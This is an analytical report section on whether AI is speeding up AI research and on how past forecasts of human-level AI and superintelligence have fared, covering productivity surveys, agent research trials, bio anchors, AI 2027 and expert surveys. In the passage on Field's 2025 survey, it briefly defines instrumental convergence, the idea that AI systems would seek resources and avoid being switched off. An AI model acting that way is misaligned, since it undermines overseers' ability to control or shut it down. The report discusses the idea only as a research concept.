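The measured effect of AI gets smaller as the measure gets closer to research progress. Anthropic reported that each of its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a survey published alongside Claude Mythos Preview, its staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. Technical workers whom METR surveyed in 2026 put the gain at 1.4 to 2 times. In September 2026, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

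These figures are compatible because engineers can merge more lines than they need, overestimate how much time AI saves them, or save time on work that was not delaying the next model. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*, METR warned Anthropic that staff surveys of this kind rarely give well-calibrated answers. METR also objected that research could accelerate substantially before AI automates all of it, so a company should not wait for full automation before worrying.

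There has been at least one burst of unusually fast progress. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post about Mythos Preview, used the ECI to argue that Anthropic had made about half a year's normal progress in two months. It also asked whether this was the start of a faster trend, but one model is too little evidence to tell. If Anthropic had then gone back to its normal pace for ten months, it would have made 16 months' progress in a year, well short of the 24 months needed for a doubling.

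METR estimated in November that Anthropic's pace had doubled in a year. This estimate is newer than Anthropic's finding but does not necessarily overturn it, because a company can also speed up by hiring more people and buying more chips. Isolating AI's contribution would require knowing how fast Anthropic would have progressed with the same people and chips but without Claude, and nobody has run that experiment.

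*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track other signs of automation, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital (mainly computing) rather than people. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of researchers with differing views, concluded that the existing evidence was not good enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. The companies have published much more since the workshop, but mostly about how much they use AI.

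### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues used some of these figures to estimate whether feedback is already strong enough for what they call self-sustaining acceleration. They mean that progress in AI would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. The simple model assumes that doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. They replaced this assumption with two quantities that somebody could measure, so their condition is

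r × (rise in research effort per point of ECI) × (ECI points gained from better software) > 1

The third term is about 6.5. It comes from the relationship between models' ECI scores and the computing power used to train them, assuming that better software helps as much as more computing power. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score. If r is 1, the product exceeds 1 when each extra ECI point raises research effort by at least 15%.

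To measure AI's progress towards this threshold, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When the older model came out, studies had not clearly found that AI helped engineers. If AI now makes Anthropic's staff four times as productive, as they estimated, their productivity has risen by about 9% per point. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, it would have had to rise nearly twelvefold.

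The 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely exaggerated, and a twofold gain would give only about 4% per point. The estimate also measures only people's work, which is one of several inputs to research. If people account for a third of the cost, making them four times as productive raises total research effort by only about 60%, which works out to 3% per point.

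But the threshold could also be lower than 15%. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point. A gain of 9% would then be enough. Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the loop does not yet sustain itself is reasonable on their central figures, but the estimates are too uncertain to rule out that it already does.

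An average over 16 points may also hide a recent change. If AI contributed nothing to research over the first eight points and produced the whole fourfold gain over the last eight, the recent gain would be about 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be increasing, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

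A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still add a lot to progress. At 9% per point, each 1% rise in software efficiency raises research effort by about 0.56%, which eventually raises efficiency by another 0.56%, then by 0.32%, and so on. The total, including the original 1%, is about 2.3%. Progress would level off if companies stopped adding people and chips, but while they keep adding them, feedback of this strength would eventually more than double the effect of those additions. People who argue about whether an intelligence explosion has begun tend to overlook this kind of feedback, although it may be the most relevant possibility for the next few years.

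The calculation also leaves out money. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which buy more chips, and those chips are used to produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues set this larger loop aside partly because it is slower. The loop could strengthen the case for acceleration, but it depends on customers, factories and power stations, and communities can block data centres.

### Agents with an open research question

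The companies' figures mostly concern work that people had already divided into tasks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents entire research problems. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents could not look up the answers, and the papers' authors graded the agents' work.

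One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for spreadsheet-like tables is given data that no longer resemble the data it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of AI use, additional credit for experiments and full internet access.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Eleven collaborators had predicted how the agents would fail. Nine of them expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix, but this did not happen.

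On a scale from 1 to 6, the authors gave the agents' two papers a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections. The agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to those the human researchers had started with, but abandoned the ambitious ones after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would, which its grader called a "proof by example" fallacy.

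Kirgis and colleagues also gave the agents access to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have started again with better data. If AI reviewers can recognise good research, developers could use their verdicts to train AI to do better research, as they already use automatic checks to train AI to write better code. But both papers were bad, so the reviewers may reject good papers too.

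No people attempted the same questions under the same conditions. The original authors worked on them for months, and a good researcher might also fail to produce a NeurIPS paper in six days. But the agents spent less than half of their budget for AI use and stopped hours before the deadline, so a shortage of time does not explain the result.

The graders knew that a machine had written the papers and had their own preferred answers to the questions. Two of the study's leaders, Kapoor and Narayanan, are known for arguing that AI is a normal technology. The team published the reviews and most of the records so that others can check the grading, and the scores were low enough that a little bias would not change the conclusion. But two questions are a very small sample, and stronger models have appeared since. When the team repeated one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different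 software, the agent made nearly all the same mistakes. In later tests in November, METR found a similar weakness in designing research, along with signs of improvement.

Agents do much better when a computer can score the result. Kirgis and colleagues cite several evaluations in which agents beat experts, including one on making a small language model train faster. In a limited test of judgement, Anthropic compared Claude's choices about the next step in a research project with those of its researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025. Choosing a good next step is much easier than finding a good question and noticing after days of work that the whole approach has failed.

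Agents that cannot write an acceptable paper could still speed up AI development a great deal if most progress at the frontier comes from steadily improving known scores rather than from open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much comes from each.

Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely to begin with narrow abilities such as programming and mathematics than with abilities that are hard to score. The resulting AI could be an extraordinary programmer without being a superintelligence. It might then discover a way for AI to learn new things from very little experience, which would quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress, but nobody has measured how likely that is.

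## Past forecasts and expert surveys

People have predicted human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of the dates they gave have passed without it.

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) dates the line to 1965, while Muehlhauser (2016), whose research for the funder Open Philanthropy traced early forecasts, dates it to 1960. In 1957 Simon had also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that his intelligence explosion would come in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to 1994, give or take ten years.

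Muehlhauser thinks later writers have exaggerated some of this hype. Just after the famous sentence, Simon wrote that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as rough manual work and face-to-face services, so he may not have meant human-level AI. But people could keep a comparative advantage even if machines did everything better, just as a lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by leaving the typing to him. Simon's claim about what machines would be capable of was still wrong.

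Another well-known but less reliable quotation comes from a 1970 Life magazine article, which reported that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said so, and the article also misnames Alan Turing as "Ronald".

Computer scientists surveyed in 1972 were less hasty than the period's famous quotations suggest. Of 67 British and American respondents working in or near AI, 27% expected human-level systems within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. The first two periods had ended by 2022, so if AI has still not reached human level, about 59% of the respondents were too early.

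### Whether AI is always twenty years away

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for AI of roughly human ability. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint of a range or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% chance.

The dates experts predicted for AI often differed by fifty years. About a third of them (21 of 62) fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, which fits the joke that AI is always twenty years away. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan, so the data did not support another common joke, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death.

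Armstrong and Sotala (2012) also claimed that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from other people's. Critics of AI forecasting liked this finding, but it came from a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that Armstrong and Sotala took one spreadsheet column to show whether a person was an expert, when it recorded how the person had reached a prediction. I. J. Good and Ray Kurzweil were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. Sotala accepted the correction in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), and Armstrong then divided the predictions by the forecaster's occupation.

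| Forecasters | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The data are sparse, but people trying to build general AI expected it much sooner than other AI researchers did. They may have known more, or they may have chosen the work because they were optimistic.

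This record is biased in a way that better coding would not fix. Until human-level AI exists, a forecast of its arrival can be shown wrong only if it was too early. A 1970 forecast of 2100 may be wrong by many decades, but nobody can show that yet. Failed dates are therefore poor evidence that forecasters are usually too hasty, although they are good evidence that eminent scientists can be badly wrong about AI. Forecasts of intermediate steps are a better test because they can be shown to be too early or too late.

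### The biological-anchors report

Armstrong and Sotala also gave reasons to expect poor forecasts. Experts learn to judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right, and nobody who forecasts human-level AI gets that feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress that comes from grind, meaning a lot of work and money, from progress that needs a new insight. Forecasters can often predict grind but find insights much harder. Anyone who expects human-level AI once computers are powerful enough therefore has to show that no new insight is needed.

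The most influential forecast of the early 2020s was of this kind. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated when developers would be able to afford enough computing to train a human-level system. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains her method:

1. Guess how much computation the training would need, using several comparisons with biology (the "anchors"). One starts from the computing capacity of the human brain, and another from all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution.
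2. Take a weighted average of the guesses.
3. Estimate how fast effective compute will grow, from spending, the price of computing and better algorithms.
4. Calculate when the supply will reach the requirement.

Her central date was in the 2050s. The blogger Scott Alexander thinks most of her premises have held up. AI has improved mainly because developers used more computing power, and nothing since has overturned that approach. Her forecasts of spending and the price of computing were also close.

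Cotra greatly underestimated how quickly algorithms would improve. She assumed they would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while later measurements put the figure at about 3. Over ten years, the first rate gives a 14-fold gain and the second a 59,000-fold one. Her main source was a study of how quickly the computing needed to match the image-recognition system AlexNet had fallen, and algorithms have since improved faster on frontier AI than they did on that easier task. She then lowered the study's rate because researchers can improve more quickly on a well-defined benchmark than on general ability. She said she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

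A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that effective compute has to grow by twelve orders of magnitude, or a trillionfold, from its level in 2020. The wait in years is

years = 12 / log₁₀(yearly growth)

The wait is about 22 years if growth is 3.6-fold a year, as Cotra expected, but under 12 years at the measured rate of 10.7-fold. This calculation simplifies Cotra's model, but correcting the growth rates has a similar effect on Tom Davidson's later version, moving its forecast for human-level AI from 2043 to 2030.

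Human-level AI has not arrived, so Astral Codex Ten compares Cotra's date with current forecasts, which are twenty years earlier. So far, only her inputs can be checked. If human-level AI arrives in 2055, her original date will have been very accurate, and the mistake about algorithms will have cancelled out some other mistake. Alexander also helped to write AI 2027, a scenario with much earlier dates, so he is not a neutral judge of what is now plausible.

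A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested a less flattering explanation, that social pressure had largely determined Cotra's forecast in advance. If she had used a higher figure for algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the date again seemed respectable. Alexander replied that she had little freedom because only one suitable study of algorithmic progress existed. The commenter answered that when Cotra shortened her forecast to 2040 in 2022, she made about five changes to the model, and none of them simply raised that figure. She evidently had some freedom, though this does not show that she misused it. If the commenter's explanation is right, social pressure made Cotra too cautious, whereas the usual complaint is that AI-safety researchers extrapolate too quickly.

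### AI 2027 and its critic

The AI Futures Project published AI 2027 in April 2025. In the scenario, AI companies automate their own research during 2027 and superintelligence soon follows. The timeline model behind it forecast only when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply.

The project estimated the date in two ways. One method extended METR's trend in time horizons to the length at which the forecasters thought an AI would count as a superhuman coder. The other estimated when AI would reach the top score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, then added time for the differences between those tasks and real work at an AI company.

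titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, argued that neither method had a sound theoretical basis or a good fit to past data. titotal is the pseudonym of a computational physicist, and the model had only about 300 lines of code. Much of the dispute concerns superexponential growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. The authors gave this kind of growth a 45% weight.

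If the horizon's next doubling takes five months and growth is exponential, ten doublings take 50 months and twenty take 100. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the last, ten take 33 months, twenty take 44, and the horizon becomes infinite after 50. That date is the same whether the horizon starts at one minute or one day, so a forecaster who assumes such a curve has largely fixed the answer before looking at how good AI is today.

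The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defends the assumption of superexponential growth. Besides its argument about infinite horizons, it argues that long tasks have more in common with one another than short ones do. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks may require new knowledge, but a system that could manage a 1,000-year project would need few new skills to manage a 2,000-year one. This is plausible, but it gives little indication of where on the curve the speed-up should begin, which heavily affects the forecast. The project admits that its reasoning was underdeveloped when it published the model, but now thinks that superexponential growth deserved more weight.

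It accepted other criticisms and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, including a bug in how the code calculated AI's effect on the speed of research. Fixing that bug moved the median date for a superhuman coder nine months later. All the corrections together, including those from another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median of the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029, using co-author Eli Lifland's preferred settings. The median wait from publication grew from 28 months to 55, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

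titotal did not offer a better model, and thinks people should not base major life decisions on weak ones. Lifland replied that nobody can avoid the question. A person deciding whether to spend years in law school is betting on what AI will do to legal careers, even if they refuse to give a number. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* adds that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data.

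Lifland is right that a rough estimate can be better than none, but readers also need to know how rough it is. A median forecast should count for very little by itself if the predicted wait nearly doubles once outsiders check the code. The corrections did not overturn the more modest claim that a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 was a serious possibility.

The AI Futures Project has also graded its scenario against events and estimated that progress was well below the pace it had described. At two-thirds of that pace, for example, a development due two years after publication would take three. The delay could grow beyond that, because the later part of the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, and a late start to that feedback delays everything after it. The project had previously moved its forecasts later, but an update in 2026 moved them slightly earlier.

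### Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Such AI would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, work on its own for weeks at a time, and run as millions of copies. It would be at least human-level by most definitions, including this report's, and so many fast copies might count as superintelligence.

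In late 2025 an author at Redwood Research, an AI-safety organisation, gave this forecast a probability of about 6%, mainly because it required progress far faster than existing trends. The author still thought transformative AI was more likely than not within ten years.

Anthropic had published no intermediate predictions, so the author worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 to estimate what should happen before then. By September 2026, AI would be making research engineers about five times as fast and succeeding on most engineering tasks that take a person many months. By December, it would be able to do all, or nearly all, research engineering. Progress has fallen well short of the September prediction. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed on most research tasks of four to eight hours, and the technical workers METR surveyed estimated their gain from AI at about twofold or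 less.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was right that AI would write a growing share of code, but one of his shorter-term forecasts was too early. He expected AI to write 90% of code by some point between June and September 2025. Redwood Research judged that this had not happened, although the answer depends on which code one counts. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic.

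The larger forecast has not formally failed. Redwood Research proposes counting it as false if, at the start of July 2027, AI clearly cannot automate AI research, remote scientific work or most remote office jobs. If Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%, one miss would not discredit its judgement, because half of such forecasts should fail. After a miss, it would still be reasonable to expect the company to say that it had been wrong and to give a longer timeline in its next forecast.

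### Forecasts that were too cautious

The same post erred in the other direction by predicting too little progress. It extended METR's trend to a time horizon of 16 hours at the end of 2026, but METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was already at least 16 hours by May. Progress was above the trend, but by much less than Anthropic's forecast required.

On 14 January 2026 a METR researcher made a similar forecast. The long-run trend implied a time horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because growth might have sped up, the researcher chose a median of 24 hours, with an 80% chance that the result would be below about 40. Weeks later Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. It succeeded at least some of the time on 14 of the 19 tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours. The researcher called the forecast much too conservative in Planned Obsolescence's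 *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December.

The 12-hour time horizon in February made the forecast of 24 hours in December look very low, because only one more doubling was needed and ten months remained. It did not strictly refute the forecast. METR's tasks can no longer measure such long horizons reliably, so it may never be possible to test either the 24-hour or the 100-hour figure fairly.

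The researcher also explained why long tasks might become easier than the trend implies. A company can divide a six-month project among many workers, even though two people cannot usefully share the fixing of one small bug. If an AI can reliably do 80-hour tasks, other AIs might manage copies of it through much longer projects. The researcher did not expect this to work fully, because planning the division is itself a long task. Even after the surprise, the researcher kept the probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026 at 10%.

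The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and successful forecasters. In 2026 it concluded that recent results on benchmarks, including coding benchmarks, suggest that the panel's median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Ge and colleagues' logistic curve also underestimated progress.

Recent AI forecasts that extended a measured trend mostly underestimated progress, while those that added a strong acceleration, as AI 2027 and Anthropic did, mostly overestimated it. These are only a handful of forecasts over less than two years, and they are not independent, since several relied on the same METR chart. But they suggest that forecasters were hasty more in assuming acceleration than in extending the trend.

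### A sceptic's retraction

Dylan Matthews, then a journalist at Vox, attended an effective-altruism conference in 2015 and was alarmed to find so many people discussing AI risk. He wrote that a nonexistent technology was distracting a movement able to help the world's poorest people. In 2026 he retracted this, saying he had obviously been wrong.

Many people still reason as he did when he made this mistake. He had assumed that if AI were going to matter so much, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it. He now thinks they were worse at prediction than he had supposed, or had less reason to try. He had also distrusted any argument that required several leaps of imagination. He still considers such arguments risky, but this one worked very well.

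Matthews credits the people he met with expecting AI to improve quickly and become hugely important, though they disagreed about how dangerous it would be. He also praises forecasts about AI in 2025 that Cotra and another forecaster, Peter Wildeford, made at the end of 2024. He says their main error was greatly underestimating AI companies' revenue.

None of this shows that they were right about superintelligence. Someone who predicted in 2015 that AI would become one of the world's most important technologies has already been proved right, and would still be right if progress stopped tomorrow at systems that are excellent at programming and unreliable at much else. That success is a good reason to take the same people's other forecasts seriously, but a weaker reason to believe a forecast about machines far beyond human ability, because nobody has yet been able to check their predictions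 against such a machine.

Matthews accepts part of this. He still doubts that AI will soon run robot factories in the desert, and he mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists whose speculation turned out badly. A fair record of futurists should include groups like theirs as well as the group whose bet turned out to be right. Matthews now works for the organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which funded some of the research he praises.

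### What the large surveys asked

Large surveys show the range of opinion better than the 2022 and 2024 interviews, but their forecasts are not necessarily more accurate than those of individual forecasters.

Grace (2015), in *Update on all the AI predictions*, found that recent surveys quite consistently gave a date between 2040 and 2050 for a 50% chance of human-level AI. Her group, AI Impacts, then began its own surveys of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do it better and more cheaply than people. The table gives the years by which the combined answers gave each a 50% chance.

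| AI Impacts survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | Late 2130s |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for tasks barely changed over six years, then moved 13 years earlier in the year between the last two surveys, when ChatGPT was released. Revising a forecast after such a surprise is reasonable, but the size of the revision shows that the earlier date did not rest on firm knowledge. As a group, these researchers were more cautious in the earlier survey than in the latest one.

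In 2022, AI Impacts also asked respondents to assume that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to estimate how soon after that point machines would be vastly better than people at all professions. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 60% chance within thirty. Most respondents therefore thought superintelligence would probably follow within thirty years, but few expected it immediately.

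In a survey for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% of 475 respondents, most of them academics, thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would yield general intelligence. Sceptics often cite this figure, and it counts against the view that scale alone will bring today's methods to human level.

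But the AAAI asked about a method, not a date. A researcher who expects human-level AI in 2032 after two more inventions should answer "unlikely", just like one who expects it in 2200. The answer also depends on what counts as a current approach. When developers trained language models to reason at length, some people considered this a new idea and others considered it more scaling.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026. It used a demanding definition of AGI: AI that is better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming this happens, the median forecast year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests).

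Without the condition, the chance by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%, so the typical expert still thought it more likely than not that AGI by this definition would arrive after 2050 or never. This is much later than the AI Futures Project or Anthropic expects. However, by the institute's own account, the panel's median expert has been underestimating progress on benchmarks.

### How the question and the sample change the answer

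In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the forecast date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, while the date for machines doing every occupation was 2116. The two dates should be almost the same, because an occupation is a collection of tasks. Respondents may have pictured a laboratory demonstration when they read about tasks, and a world without jobs when they read about occupations. Because the gap is so large, sceptics and believers can both cite the survey to support their views.

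AI Impacts also found that people give later forecasts when asked how likely human-level AI is by a given year than when asked for the year in which it reaches a given probability. Someone with a clear view of the future would give matching answers to both, so many respondents seem to form a view while reading the question.

The term "human-level" is also unclear. Grace found that some people used it to mean software that could undercut human workers, others a near-perfect replica of a person, and others a system with human-like thinking that could not yet replace anybody. Some required the system to cost no more than a person, and some required it to be conscious.

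Survey results also depend on who responds. In Armstrong's corrected figures, researchers working on general AI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years. Optimists are more likely to join such projects, and Grace adds that early dates are more likely to be published. Surveys of conference authors avoid part of this problem, but only about 15% of the people AI Impacts invited in 2023 took part. People who find the subject absurd may ignore the invitation, and so may people who are too busy building AI systems. The AAAI's respondents were mostly academics, who may know less than company researchers about unreleased models but don't own company shares that could gain value from hype.

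In 2025, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts about their knowledge of the arguments for worrying about AI. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek resources and avoid being switched off. The experts least familiar with such ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe.

Safety researchers can take Field's correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and concern about AI as a sign that many sceptics have never met the case they reject. But people who find the worry silly may also choose not to read about it, while those who find it gripping do. Field's sample was small, and a correlation cannot separate these explanations. Instrumental convergence is also an argument about danger, and an expert can know it well while doubting that superintelligence is near. The finding does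 mean that an AI researcher's opinion on this subject is often not an expert opinion in the usual sense, because someone can be good at training models without having studied where they might lead.

Survey medians have changed surprisingly little over the longer run. When the best-known AI could play simple video games, Grace reported dates in the 2040s. In 2026, after models had won olympiad medals and nearly completed FrontierMath, the Forecasting Research Institute's two medians were 2047 and 2050. The definitions and samples differ, so the comparison is rough. The earlier respondents may have predicted the next decade's progress very accurately, or people may answer "around the middle of the century" when they have no good way to estimate a date.

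### Direction, date and what nobody can score yet

The people who most clearly got the direction wrong expected AI to stay unimportant or its progress to stop at a particular point, as with Matthews in 2015 and the logistic ceiling of 2026. Simon was right that a computer would become chess champion, and Amodei was right that AI would write most of the code at his own company, but both were wrong about when.

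Some forecasts of AI progress have been too early and others too late. The early pioneers made by far the largest errors, of several decades, and had almost no data to extrapolate. Since 2020, forecasters have had a trend to extend, and they have more often underestimated its speed. The exceptions are mainly forecasts that relied on AI soon automating AI research. The criticism that forecasters expect too much too soon therefore applies very well to Simon and Good, fairly well to Anthropic and the original AI 2027 model, and not at all to Cotra's report.

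Most of the disputed claims can't be settled yet. Anthropic's forecast runs to mid-2027, the corrected AI 2027 model gives a date of late 2029, and the survey medians are two decades away. Few forecasts of superintelligence itself have reached their dates. Good's date of 1978 and Eliezer Yudkowsky's of 2021 were both wrong. No dated forecast of superintelligence has come true so far, and a forecast that it will never arrive can't be confirmed by any date.
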